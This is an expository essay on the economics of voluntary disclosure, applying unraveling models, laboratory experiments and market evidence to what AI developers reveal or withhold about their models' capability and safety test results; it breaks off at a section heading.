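Evidence can be misleading as well as incomplete. A model may fail every test for a dangerous skill, yet the engineers who ran the tests may suspect it has the skill, based on small signs they can't document. *The Limits of Verifiability* (Lizzeri, Lou and Perego, 2026) studies a sender who, like these engineers, knows more than the evidence can prove, and whose interests partly match the receiver's.

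They find that a sender that must tie its claims to evidence is easier to believe but has less freedom to explain what it knows when the evidence is misleading. As a result, verification improves communication when the two sides' interests are far enough apart and hinders it when they are close enough. When interests are close, disclosing all the evidence is neither an equilibrium nor efficient.

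Suppose that a developer and a government safety institute both want above all to avoid an accident, and the developer's engineers suspect that a clean test result is wrong. Their suspicion would be useful to the institute, which would have little reason to doubt it. If the institute's rules allowed it to consider only test results, the developer could either submit the result it believed to be wrong or submit nothing, so a missing result might mean that the developer was trying not to mislead. But if the institute also accepted claims without evidence, a developer that cared only about getting approval would use them to explain away bad results. With that kind of developer, the institute would do better to insist on evidence. In practice, the institute may not know which kind it faces, because a developer's intentions are also private information.

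Lizzeri and colleagues find that unverifiable statements can also put misleading evidence in context. A developer could publish its test scores along with its engineers' opinion of how far to trust them. The opinion would be most useful when it went against the developer's interest, for example by warning that a reassuringly low score probably understated the model's capabilities.

### Telling one audience in private

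A developer with two audiences might try to disclose its capability to only one of them. Suppose the high type proves its capability to investors by showing them its test results under a confidentiality agreement. All investors regard high capability as good news, so the usual unraveling argument applies to them. The high type receives 10, and investors conclude that a developer that shows them no results is the low type.

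Regulators haven't seen the results. If they still think the two types equally likely and impose restrictions at half strength, the high type loses 6 and ends up with 4, and the low type loses 1 and ends up with −1. The low type would like to show regulators that its capability is low, but that requires proof of a maximum. If it had such proof, regulators would treat silence as a sign of high capability, and the high type would be back at −2. Private disclosure therefore fully restores the unraveling argument only if both a minimum and a maximum can be proved; otherwise investors learn the truth but regulators don't.

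Private disclosures can also leak. Starting from the equilibrium in which everyone is silent, a high type that confides in investors raises its funding from 5 to 10. If regulators find out, its loss from restrictions rises from 6 to 12. It gains 5 for certain and risks losing 6, so confiding is worthwhile as long as the chance of a leak is below five in six. A developer might therefore accept a channel that is fairly likely to leak, but it would stay silent if regulators were sure to find out.

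Grossman assumed that his seller had no lasting ties to anyone the buyer might talk to. In his market, all buyers wanted the same thing, so talk among them could only give a good seller more reason to disclose. When audiences have opposed interests, talk spreads the news to people who will act on it against the sender. The news can spread even if everyone keeps their promises of secrecy, because regulators who see investors put a large sum into a developer with no new product can guess what the investors were shown. Similarly, if a state privately proved its strength to an ally and the ally suddenly became bolder towards their common rival, the rival might infer what the ally had learned.

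## How do costs and doubts about evidence keep some developers silent?

In the five-level example, proof was free and customers knew that the developer could supply it. If either condition fails, some developers stay silent even when they have only one audience and everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Suppose that proving a level costs the developer 0.6. Developers at levels 3, 4 and 5 still prove theirs. A developer at level 2 would keep 1.4 after paying for the proof, but customers who believe that silent developers are at level 1 or 2 will pay 1.5 without it. The level 2 developer therefore stays silent, and unraveling stops one step early.

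To see how much silence these obstacles can cause, suppose instead that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and customers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no developer reveals anything, each gets 0.5, the average quality.

### When proof has a price

When disclosure is costly, only sellers above a certain quality disclose, and that quality is called the disclosure threshold. Dranove and Jin credit this result to Hart, Grossman and the economist Boyan Jovanovic. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* derives the threshold from models that Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia published in 1982 and 1983.

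A developer that pays a cost *c* to prove quality *x* is left with *x* − *c*. Silence brings the same price whatever the developer's quality, so if disclosure pays for one developer, it pays for every better one. The silent developers are therefore all those below some threshold *T*, and their average quality is *T*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

*T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*.

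When *c* is 0.3, 60% of developers stay silent, compared with 20% when it is 0.1. Once *c* reaches 0.5, no developer reveals its quality, because even one with perfect quality would keep only 0.5 after proving it, the same as it would get by staying silent with everyone else.

The step-by-step reasoning still works, but it stops before every developer reveals. With *c* at 0.1 and silence worth 0.5 at first, developers above 0.6 reveal. Silence is then worth 0.3, so those above 0.4 reveal, then those above 0.3, then those above 0.25. The cutoff keeps falling by smaller amounts but never goes below 0.2. Since all developers below 0.2 stay silent, customers are right to think poorly of a silent developer but wrong to assume it is the worst.

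Smith points out that the cost is a pure loss to the firm. Prices average 0.5 whether or not anyone discloses, so a developer that didn't yet know its quality would prefer to commit to never disclosing. With *c* at 0.1, only developers with quality above 0.6 do better than they would if nobody could prove anything. Lowering the cost of proof can increase developers' total spending on it. At a cost of 0.4, a fifth of developers disclose, and spending averages 0.08 across all developers in the market. At a cost of 0.25, half disclose, and the average rises to 0.125.

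How many developers stay silent depends on the quality of the evidence as well as its cost. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites a later result of Verrecchia's that the threshold falls as the evidence becomes more precise, because withholding precise evidence harms a firm more. For example, suppose a crude test can move customers' estimates only between 0.25 and 0.75, with every value equally likely. At a cost of 0.1, 40% of developers would then stay silent instead of 20%. Better tests of AI models could therefore lead more developers to disclose, even if the tests cost as much as the old ones.

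### Checking costs and leakage

The cost *c* has two parts. The first is the cost of checking, which consists of evaluators' fees, computing time, and staff time spent preparing records and answering questions. AI could greatly reduce this cost. The second is leakage, the harm a sender suffers because checking one fact exposes others. An evaluator that needs to see how a model reached its answers may learn how the developer trained it. Accounting researchers study a similar idea called proprietary information, which *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows.

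The effect of cheaper checking depends on whether checking or leakage makes up more of the total cost. Suppose that *c* is 0.3, so that 60% of developers are silent, and that AI then cuts the cost of checking by 90%. If checking originally made up 0.25 of the 0.3 and leakage the other 0.05, the silent share falls to 15%. If leakage made up 0.25 and checking 0.05, it falls only to 51%.

Smith warns against treating leakage as a constant, and how leakage is modeled does affect who discloses. If checking is free and leakage always takes 30% of a model's value, every developer discloses, because the developer at the top of any silent group would keep 70% of its value by disclosing and only 50% by staying silent.

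Leakage prevents more disclosure when it mainly hurts the best developers. Suppose that developers with models above 0.8 lose 0.6 to leakage if they prove their quality, because only the most advanced models involve methods that rivals want to copy. Developers below 0.8 lose nothing. Checking is still free, and a developer can either prove its exact quality or say nothing. In one equilibrium, developers above 0.8 and below about 0.43 stay silent, while those in between reveal their quality. Customers value a silent developer's model at about 0.43, and even a developer at 1 would keep only 0.4 by proving its quality. The weakest developers benefit because customers can't tell them from the strongest. Smith describes a similar result in a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer, where good news makes another party more likely to act against the firm, and the firm may disclose only middling results.

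Smith suggests asking whether a firm's good news is also good news for its competitors. If a developer proves that its engineers have made its model cheaper to run, rivals may scale back, which gives the developer a second reason to disclose. But if it proves that businesses will pay heavily for a new kind of AI agent, rivals learn that they should build one too. Many announcements about AI capabilities probably have some of both effects, since showing that a model can do something also shows competitors that it is possible.

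### "We have not run that evaluation"

A developer may also be silent because it has nothing to show. If it has published no result from a test of whether its model can help with biological weapons, the result may have been bad, or the developer may never have run the test. The run may also have failed for technical reasons, or the developer may be unsure what its model can do. In *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes on disclosure, Xu Jiang (2025) explains that investors who know of such possibilities give a silent firm some "benefit of doubt", which firms with bad news can exploit.

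In a model that Ronald Dye introduced in 1985 and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed in 1988, a developer has evidence of its quality with probability *p*. Disclosure is free, but a developer without evidence cannot prove that it has none. Developers with evidence reveal it if their quality is above a threshold *T*. A developer exactly at the threshold is indifferent between disclosure, which gives it *T*, and silence, so silence must also be worth *T*.

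Developers without evidence make up a share 1 − *p* of the total. Their average quality is ½, which is ½ − *T* above the threshold. Developers that hide a bad result make up a share *pT*, and their average quality is *T*/2 below the threshold. For the average of all silent developers to equal *T*, the excess and the shortfall must cancel out:

(1 − *p*)(½ − *T*) = *pT* × *T*/2

Doubling both sides and then adding (1 − *p*)*T*² to each gives

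(1 − *p*)(1 − *T*)² = *T*².

Now write *s* for the square root of 1 − *p*. Taking square roots gives *s*(1 − *T*) = *T*, so

*T* = *s*/(1 + *s*).

The table gives the threshold for three values of *p*, with the other columns showing shares of all developers.

| Chance of holding evidence (*p*) | Threshold (*T*) | Silent without evidence | Silent and hiding a result | All silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
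| 0.5 | 0.41 | 50% | 21% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 10% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 1% | 9% | 10% |

In the last row, nine developers are hiding a bad result for every one that has no evidence. A few developers without evidence can protect this many because their average quality is far above the threshold, while the hidden results are only slightly below it. It therefore takes many hidden results to pull the silent group's average down to the threshold. The protection also shrinks slowly as more developers obtain evidence. Cutting the share without it from 1% to 0.01% would lower the threshold only from 0.09 to 0.01.

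The threshold is always below average quality, so a developer with an above-average result never gains from hiding it in this model. One that stays silent must have a reason outside the model, such as leakage. Costs and doubts together raise the threshold more than either does alone. A cost of 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.2, and a 10% chance of having no evidence gives 0.24, but the two together give 0.35.

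*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) proves that full disclosure is never an equilibrium when receivers are unsure whether the sender knows anything. What the sender hides depends on its aims. A manager who only wants a high share price withholds very bad news and discloses moderately bad news, while a manager whose interests are close to the investors' does the opposite. By the same logic, a developer that largely shared a safety institute's goals would report a result that pointed to catastrophe, but might keep quiet about one that was merely worrying.

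Smith thinks costs more likely explain silence when managers clearly have the information, and Dye's model fits cases such as drug trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders can't predict. Silence about AI could have either cause. A developer that has finished training a model must know roughly how well it writes software, so leakage is a likely reason for saying nothing about that. Outsiders are much less sure whether the developer has run a particular test for a dangerous skill.

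### Making the excuse testable

If developers without evidence could prove that they had none, only those with something to hide would stay silent, and unraveling would start again. But proving that an evaluation was never run is harder than proving that it was, because the developer would have to rule out a run on any computer it could have used, rather than produce a single record.

A simpler remedy is for a developer to announce in advance that it will run a named test by a given date, such as a model's release. After that date, outsiders can assume that it has a result, so it can no longer use the lack of one as an excuse for silence. Jiang's lecture notes similarly predict that companies become more likely to disclose bad news as an earnings announcement approaches and investors grow surer that managers know the figures.

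A time-stamped log of every test run, open to an auditor, would help too, if the auditor could be confident it was complete. It would also make it harder to repeat a test and hide the failures, which a later section discusses. Records also need a fixed starting point. Shaofei Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of new hedge funds, which trade privately before they accept outside money. Investors don't know when this period began, so however long a record the manager shows, it might leave out bad early returns. A developer that reports no serious incidents "since May" leaves the same doubt. It could remove that doubt by counting from the day it first used the model, if outsiders can confirm the date.

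Outside evaluators could publish which models they have tested, even if developers kept control of the results. But an evaluator may profit from leaving outsiders unsure whether a model was tested. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models a seller that does not yet know its product's quality and a single certifier that sells a test. Buyers can't see whether the seller bought the test. If every seller bought it, unraveling would push the price of uncertified goods down to the value of the worst possible result. Some sellers would rather keep their product than accept that price.

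The certifier can earn more by charging a fee at which only some sellers buy the test. Buyers then cannot tell whether an uncertified product did badly or was never tested, so a seller that gets a bad result can hide it and still sell at a reasonable price. This makes the test more valuable to sellers, and the certifier captures the extra value through its fee. The certifier's pricing thus creates the uncertainty that Dye assumed.

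A regulator that wanted buyers to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise test that lumps the low results together. The worst grade would then do less damage, so all sellers would buy the test and disclose their results. Asseyer and Weksler note that only about half of US municipal bonds are sold with a credit rating, which uses a scale of around 20 steps. By contrast, they report that the Energy Star label for efficient appliances has three grades and covers 96% of the American dishwasher market. Bonds and dishwashers differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence. Still, the public might learn more from a safety test with a few broad grades than from a detailed one that most developers avoided.

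Punishing developers that hide results is another option, but deterrence gets harder as fewer of them do so. Suppose that *p* is 0.9 and that a developer hiding a result expects to pay 0.1 in fines. The level below which developers hide their results falls from 0.24 to 0.15. Because fewer silent developers are now hiding anything, the price customers will pay for a silent developer's model rises slightly, to 0.25. Ending concealment altogether would take an expected fine of 0.5, the full value of an average model, because customers would then assume that no silent developer was hiding a result and would pay that much for its model. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds a related side effect in which the risk of lawsuits over undisclosed bad news discourages companies from disclosing good news. It nevertheless concludes that stricter law may be an efficient way to get more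 information to investors.

### Bad news about a whole industry

Developers may all be keeping the same damaging secret, as the cigarette makers did in the case that Dranove and Jin trace to Milgrom and Roberts. The usual unraveling argument fails here because customers can't hold silence against a developer unless they already suspect a problem.

Suppose three AI developers sell models that would each be worth 10 without a certain danger, such as a tendency to reveal users' private data. If the danger is real, it lowers the value of the three models by 2, 4 and 6. Customers put the chance that it is real at *r*. If all three developers stay silent, each model sells for 10 − 4*r*, since the average harm would be 4. The safest developer could prove for free that its model loses only 2 and sell it for 8, but this is more than the price under silence only if *r* is greater than one half. Below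 that, the safest developer prefers silence, and the other two have even less reason to speak.

Outside evidence can end this kind of silence. If journalists or academics push *r* above one half, the safest developer gains by speaking first, and the others then face customers who know about the danger and want to know how bad each model is. A regulator could also pay the safest developer to disclose. With *r* at 0.4, silence is worth 8.4 to that developer and disclosure 8, so any payment above 0.4 would be enough. *Seeking Truth for Power*, a law review article, addresses how regulators can get information that would hurt the industry holding it. It treats the problem as a strategic game in which regulators have to consider what each firm gains by keeping quiet.

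Firms can also work together to keep *r* low. According to a timeline by Investigating Power, the president of the American Tobacco Company called the heads of all the major US tobacco companies to a meeting in New York on December 14, 1953. Evidence against tobacco was growing, and the purpose was to agree on a public relations strategy. Three weeks later, the companies ran a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. A company that had joined this common response would have found it awkward to advertise its cigarettes as the least deadly, though the meeting doesn't prove that any of them was holding back evidence of a safer brand.

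### When proof sharpens price competition

Trade associations often oppose rules that would make their members disclose more. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, mention American car dealers, whose lobbying in 1976 ended mandatory inspection and disclosure for used cars, as well as restaurants that fought hygiene grades and hospitals that fought the reporting of serious medical errors. Hotz and Xiao ask why whole industries would spend money on this if every firm except the worst wanted to reveal its quality. The associations may simply have thought the measures were poor, as the restaurants said of theirs. They may also, Hotz and Xiao suggest, have feared sharper price competition.

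*Competition and Disclosure* (Board, 2009) models two firms whose customers can buy from either or neither. The weaker firm's profit first rises with its quality and then falls, because a product that nearly matches the leader's starts a price war.

A standard model of two competing sellers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that everyone knows the leading developer's model has quality 1, and that the follower's quality *q* could be anything from 0 to 1. Customers differ in how much they care about quality, with their valuations spread evenly from 0 to 1, and running the models costs nothing. If customers know *q* and both developers set their best prices, the follower's profit per potential customer is

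*q*(1 − *q*)/(4 − *q*)².

This is highest when *q* is 4/7, or about 0.57. It is less than half that maximum when *q* is 0.9, and zero when *q* is 1, because competition between two identical products drives the price to zero.

In one equilibrium, only followers with quality between about 0.49 and 0.65 prove it, and customers correctly put the average silent follower at 0.49. A follower at 0.9 earns more than twice as much by staying silent as it would by proving its quality. The leader also benefits, making about four times the profit it would if customers knew how close its rival was. Customers are worse off because they pay more. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium if customers assume that a silent follower's product is worthless, so silence may or may not last in such a market.

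Hotz and Xiao find a similar result for products that also differ in matters of taste. Customers who are unsure about quality tend to stay with the product that suits them. If both products turn out to be good, more of those customers are willing to switch, so both firms have to cut prices.

Other models suggest that competition can reduce disclosure when disclosure is costly. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) compared two competing firms with a cartel that controls both products, and found that the cartel discloses more on average. By disclosing, the cartel can raise both prices and keep the whole benefit, while a competing firm gets only part of it. *Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction* likewise finds that two competing firms reveal less than a monopolist would, and that a firm that moves first reveals less than it would if both moved at the same time.

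These arguments apply best to developers whose models are close substitutes and whose income comes mostly from selling them. But a developer that needs to raise money has a reason to announce that it has nearly caught up with the leader, because it may gain more from investors than it loses in the resulting price war.

### The fear of setting a precedent

Publishing a good result today may make a developer's silence look more suspicious later. In Dye's model, the value of silence depends on how likely outsiders think it is that the developer holds evidence, and each disclosure can change their estimate. *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* (Grubb, 2011) studies senders that take this effect into account. Some hide good news along with the bad, and others hide some good news and disclose some bad news, so that people will be less suspicious when they say nothing. Grubb applies the model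 to Google's choice not to give analysts quarterly earnings guidance and to British prime minister Tony Blair's refusal to discuss his son's vaccinations during a scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

The earlier figures give a rough idea of what such a reputation is worth. Suppose outsiders see an even chance that a developer has a result for a certain test, so its silence is worth 0.41. If it actually has a result of 0.6, publishing would gain it 0.19. But if publishing convinces outsiders that it has results for this test nine times out of ten, its silence will be worth only 0.24 from then on. It will then lose 0.17 each time it has a very bad result to hide, so two such results would outweigh the gain from publishing.

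An unusually good score makes the problem worse, because part of it is probably luck and the next score is likely to be lower. Dranove and Jin list this among the reasons why sellers withhold good results. AI developers face a further difficulty because models keep getting more capable. A developer that could show that this year's model gives no useful help with biological weapons might still not publish the result, because it doubts that it could say the same of next year's model.

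## Does unraveling happen in experiments and markets?

When a company stays silent, outsiders can rarely tell why. Disclosure may have cost too much, or the company may have had no evidence. Its customers may also not have realized that silence was bad news, so it had no reason to speak. Researchers can separate these explanations in a laboratory by making disclosure free and giving every sender evidence. If some senders still stay silent, the likely reason is how people interpret silence.

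Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran such an experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a game much like the five-level example. In their main sessions, 324 people, most of them undergraduates, played 45 rounds at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In each round, a computer paired senders and receivers anonymously and showed each sender a secret number from 1 to 5, with all five equally likely. The sender could report the number or skip, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of a half.

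Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. Senders gained 17 points from a guess of 2, for example, but lost 29 from a guess of 1. Since everyone knew the rules, in theory every sender with a 2 or more should have reported it, and receivers should have taken silence to mean 1.

Two groups received no feedback after each round. One kept the same roles throughout, and the other switched roles at random. A third group also switched roles, but its members saw the true number, the guess and their own earnings after every round.

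| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

### Why silence paid

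Senders with a 4 or 5 behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts, but more than half of those with a 2 stayed silent when there was no feedback. Because receivers guessed about half a point too high after silence, senders with a 2 did slightly better on average by staying silent than by reporting their number, and senders with a 1 did much better. Only those who hid a 3 or higher were making a mistake.

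Senders seem to have understood this. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked them what receivers had guessed on average when a sender stayed silent. Senders in fixed roles said 2.27, and the true figure was 2.24.

Receivers were worse at judging senders. Without feedback, they thought that about 27% of senders with a 2 had reported it, when 42% or 43% had. They also underestimated how often senders reported a 3, and therefore overestimated how often a silent sender had a middling number. Even people who played both roles hid low numbers as senders and were too trusting as receivers. These are averages, however, and when Jin and colleagues estimated how naive each receiver was, most were either close to fully naive, as if they inferred nothing from silence, or close to not naive at all.

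Receivers would also have been wrong to be as sceptical as the theory predicts and always guess 1 after silence. A few senders hid high numbers, so the best guess in the fixed-role group was about 1.6.

Receivers' guesses stayed too trusting in further tests. When the researchers raised the stakes tenfold, receivers fell 9% short of the best earnings available to them, compared with 10.5% before, a difference that could easily be chance. With ten secret numbers instead of five, receivers guessed 3.4 after silence when the true average was 2.6. Another 212 people at New York University overestimated hidden numbers by 0.45, almost the same as the 0.48 at Harvard under the same conditions.

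### What people learned from feedback

With feedback after every round, receivers almost stopped overestimating silent senders. In the first 15 rounds, they guessed 2.19 on average after silence, when the true average was 1.90. In the last 15, they guessed 1.50, and the true average was 1.46. By the last five rounds, every sender with a 3 reported it, as did two-thirds of those with a 2. In the five-level example, the average level of silent senders is 1.5 once only levels 1 and 2 are silent, so this group was about two steps down the chain. The fixed-role group without feedback made no such progress, and its receivers still guessed 0.59 too high in the last 15 rounds.

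Receivers learned mainly from finding out that they had guessed wrong. Those who saw that they had just guessed too high lowered their next guess by about 0.4 more than those who had made the same mistake without finding out.

Statistics were much less effective. After the 45 rounds, the researchers showed the two groups with changing roles how often senders in their session had reported and hidden each number, which was enough information to calculate the average hidden number. All the participants then played five more rounds. In the group that had previously received no feedback, the average guess after silence was 2.13 just before they saw the counts and 2.17 afterwards, while the true average stayed near 1.6. If customers of AI companies are similar, a published table of what each developer discloses might do little to make them more sceptical.

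Learning may not carry over to new situations either. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Schipper (2018) in which participants had trouble applying what they had learned with one range of numbers to another. A customer who has learned to distrust a missing score on one AI test may have to learn this again when a new test replaces it.

### When unraveling comes closer to completion

Competitive bidding may bring prices closer to what the theory predicts than individual guesses are. In an earlier experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), sellers decided whether to disclose an asset's quality to buyers who bid against one another. According to Jin and colleagues, both the quality of the undisclosed assets and the prices buyers paid for them unraveled. They caution that auctions introduce their own biases. For instance, the most optimistic bidder often wins, though a buyer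 who overpays for a bad asset also has good reason to be more careful next time.

Unraveling was also nearly complete in a game with only two possible facts to disclose. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021), 384 students played 25 rounds with full feedback. A computer drew a ball from an urn containing one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Under one set of rules, the sender could only report the true colour or say nothing, while the other set also allowed the sender to lie.

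The researchers scored the messages by how much a perfectly rational receiver could have learned from them, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the ball's colour every time). When senders have little ability to commit in advance, the theory predicts a score of 1 if messages are verifiable and 0 if senders can lie. In the last ten rounds, the actual scores were 0.90 with verifiable messages and 0.00 when senders could lie. The receiver needs only one step of reasoning here, because a sender with a red ball would have said so and a silent sender's ball must therefore be blue. With five levels, the reasoning takes more steps and more people fail to complete it. This is another possible argument for giving safety tests only a few broad grades.

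In another version, senders announced a plan before they saw the ball and had to stick to it. The best plan with verifiable messages is to stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones. A silent sender's ball is then red half the time, which is just enough for a rational receiver to guess red. In theory, senders convey the same amount of information, 0.5, whether or not they can lie. In the experiment, they conveyed 0.77 with verifiable messages and 0.34 without. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who acted as if they had made no commitment. With verifiable messages, such senders disclosed good news that they would have done better to withhold.

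### Labels, grades and rankings

Markets show a similar mix of disclosure and silence. Before the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required labels on most American foods, makers of salad dressing could choose whether to print one. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) found that every low-fat dressing had a label and that most of the fattier ones did not. Unraveling started with the lowest-fat dressings, as the theory predicts, but stopped early, leaving unlabeled dressings that varied widely in fat. Once labels were mandatory, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales. Shoppers who had already assumed the worst about them would have had no reason to switch. Some shoppers may not have thought about fat until they saw the label.

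Jin and colleagues note that many restaurants likewise did not post their hygiene grades until they had to, although some cities send them a scorecard to put on the door. Posting a card costs almost nothing, so a more plausible explanation is that customers are too trusting of restaurants that don't post a grade. Diners seldom find out how clean a kitchen was, so they get little of the feedback that made receivers more sceptical in the laboratory.

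Business schools depart from the theory in a different way, since the top-ranked schools are the least likely to mention their rankings. Luca and Smith (2014), in *Strategic Disclosure*, checked the main web pages of 240 American business schools for any mention of a ranking. They found one at 9% of the top ten *U.S. News & World Report* schools, 40% of those ranked 11 to 25, and 88% of those ranked 26 to 50. The share fell to about two-thirds for the lowest-ranked and unranked schools.

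Top schools probably gain little from posting their rank because applicants already know which schools are at the top. Leaving it out may even signal confidence in their reputation, which economists call countersignalling. In support of this, Luca and Smith found that business schools that appeared more often in the *New York Times* were less likely to post a ranking. By the same reasoning, outsiders should not infer much when a leading AI developer leaves out a routine capability score. They can infer more from silence about safety, since a developer's reputation for capable models is little evidence of how safe those models are.

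Among the schools that mentioned rankings, 72% obscured the details. A school in 20th place that calls itself "top 20" would not deceive the customers in Grossman's model, who would assume it was exactly 20th. But some schools called themselves top-ranked without saying that this was only within their region, or quoted an old ranking and left out the current one. Schools also chose which list to cite. None of the top 50 mentioned being on the Princeton Review's unordered list of good business schools, but 30% of the unranked schools did.

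### Films that critics have not seen

Film studios usually show a new film to critics before it opens, but they sometimes withhold it so that no reviews appear in time for the first audiences. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013), in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, studied 1,414 films that opened widely in the United States from 2000 to 2009. Studios withheld about one in nine. Critics later rated the withheld films about 32 percentile points below the rest on average, so a lack of early reviews was a sign of lower quality.

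Audiences do not seem to have treated withholding a film from critics as a bad sign. Withheld films took 20% to 30% more at the American box office than reviewed films of similar quality, budget and advertising. Filmgoers later rated them lower than critics' reviews would have predicted, as if they had expected something better. Brown and colleagues warn that withholding may not have caused the extra revenue, because studios may choose to withhold films that would have sold well anyway. But an early draft of their companion paper, *To Review or Not to Review?*, found no premium in foreign markets or DVD sales. Critics had usually reviewed the films by then, so this fits the idea that the American premium arose because audiences didn't know how good the films were.

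The same draft estimated that filmgoers reason through only one or two steps of the unraveling argument. Studios appear to have assumed that filmgoers reason further than that, and so withheld fewer films from critics than would have been profitable. Studios may have learned over time, since they withheld about 6% of films from 2000 to 2005 and 18% from 2006 to 2009, and the premium was clear only in the later period. A studio sees the takings of every film it releases, whereas a disappointed filmgoer may not know that critics hadn't seen the film. Feedback to receivers led to more disclosure in the laboratory, but in the film market the senders got most of the feedback, and disclosure declined.

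### A market for AI lemons

Disclosure can also fail to benefit sellers if buyers use the information poorly. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI* with 330 people, who each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones ("lemons") 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons.

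Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons. The table shows how often a randomly chosen system would be right, and how many more correct answers participants gave when they had labels.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Accuracy of a random pick | Accuracy of a random pick with a high label | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
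|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Labels didn't change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. With nine lemons, labels helped little, because three of the four high-scoring systems were lemons and people would usually do better deciding for themselves than delegating to any system they were likely to pick. A last group faced nine lemons with full disclosure, which identified the one good system for certain. This group gave three more correct answers per ten decisions than people who saw only names.

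Yet even they delegated only 58% of their decisions, although earlier studies suggest that people are right 50% to 60% of the time on such tasks. They earned about a fifth less than they would have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons. Such reluctance reduces a developer's reward for proving that its system is good.

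The researchers, not the sellers, decided what to disclose in this experiment, so a missing label gave buyers no information about the system. The results therefore concern how buyers use information, not how they interpret a seller's silence. Participants learned after every decision whether it had been correct, but their estimates of how many systems were lemons barely improved, which suggests that quick feedback isn't always enough to correct buyers' beliefs.

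### Regulators, investors and states

None of these experiments used regulators, professional investors or government officials as receivers. Such receivers have a clear advantage because they can get advice. The participants who misread silence failed at a calculation that an analyst could do in a few minutes. Some people hardly ever make this mistake, so an institution can also give the job to one of them. High stakes alone are a weaker reason for optimism, because multiplying the stakes by ten made little difference in the laboratory.

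But they get fewer chances to learn. A regulator might assess only a handful of major AI models in a year and never discover what a silent developer was hiding. Theory can partly make up for this, but a regulator that always assumed the worst could be as wrong as a receiver who always guessed 1. To do better, it would need to know what past silences had concealed, which it could find out by testing released models on the skills for which their developers had published no results.

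Investors probably most resemble the bidders in the auction experiment, because they compete with one another and can partly check their earlier guesses against each new set of company accounts. But many AI developers have been private companies, whose shares sceptics cannot easily bet against, so the most trusting investors may strongly influence the share price.

Senders in all these settings can probably judge how trusting their receivers are. Student senders could do so to within a few hundredths of a point, and companies and governments have professional staff. Senders respond to the scepticism they expect, so a sceptical regulator will get little disclosure unless developers know it is sceptical. In the early 2000s, studios showed critics films that they could profitably have withheld, apparently because they overestimated how sceptical audiences were. A regulator might likewise get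 more disclosure by saying in advance how it will interpret a missing test result.

States get the least feedback to learn from. They may deal with a particular rival over a particular weapon only once, and may not find out what the rival's silence meant unless they fight. The direction of their mistakes is also harder to predict. Receivers in the secret-number game knew that every sender wanted a high guess, so they could err only by trusting silence too much or too little. A government that hears nothing about a rival's AI must first decide whether the rival would rather seem strong or weak.

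## What do AI developers reveal today, and what does their silence signal?

When a leading developer releases a model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores and a system card, which describes how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, including while only its own staff are using them. Laws in some places now require some of these disclosures, but developers still decide most of what to include.

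AI developers could report much more than they do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information they could share, including ongoing training runs, the results of internal and external safety tests, and near misses. It proposes that developers should share details of how a model is built only with governments, because those details are commercially sensitive. They could also share information about risks and safeguards with independent experts and other developers.

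The information developers leave out fits that division fairly well. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025, although new questions and newly added companies may explain part of the drop. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI scored 14. IBM is not among the leaders in capability, and a company loses little by describing methods that few rivals want to copy.

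Some answers are also true without being very informative. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the same index, lists Anthropic's sources of training data: web crawling, its own products, licences, human annotators and internal generation. Most large developers could probably give the same list. An outsider should infer little about the quality or legality of the data from what the list leaves out, because developers have an obvious reason to withhold details that could help competitors. A customer in Grossman's market, by contrast, would assume the worst about the omissions. Silence about how people misuse a released model deserves more suspicion, since that information would help competitors less.

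### Bad news in the risk reports

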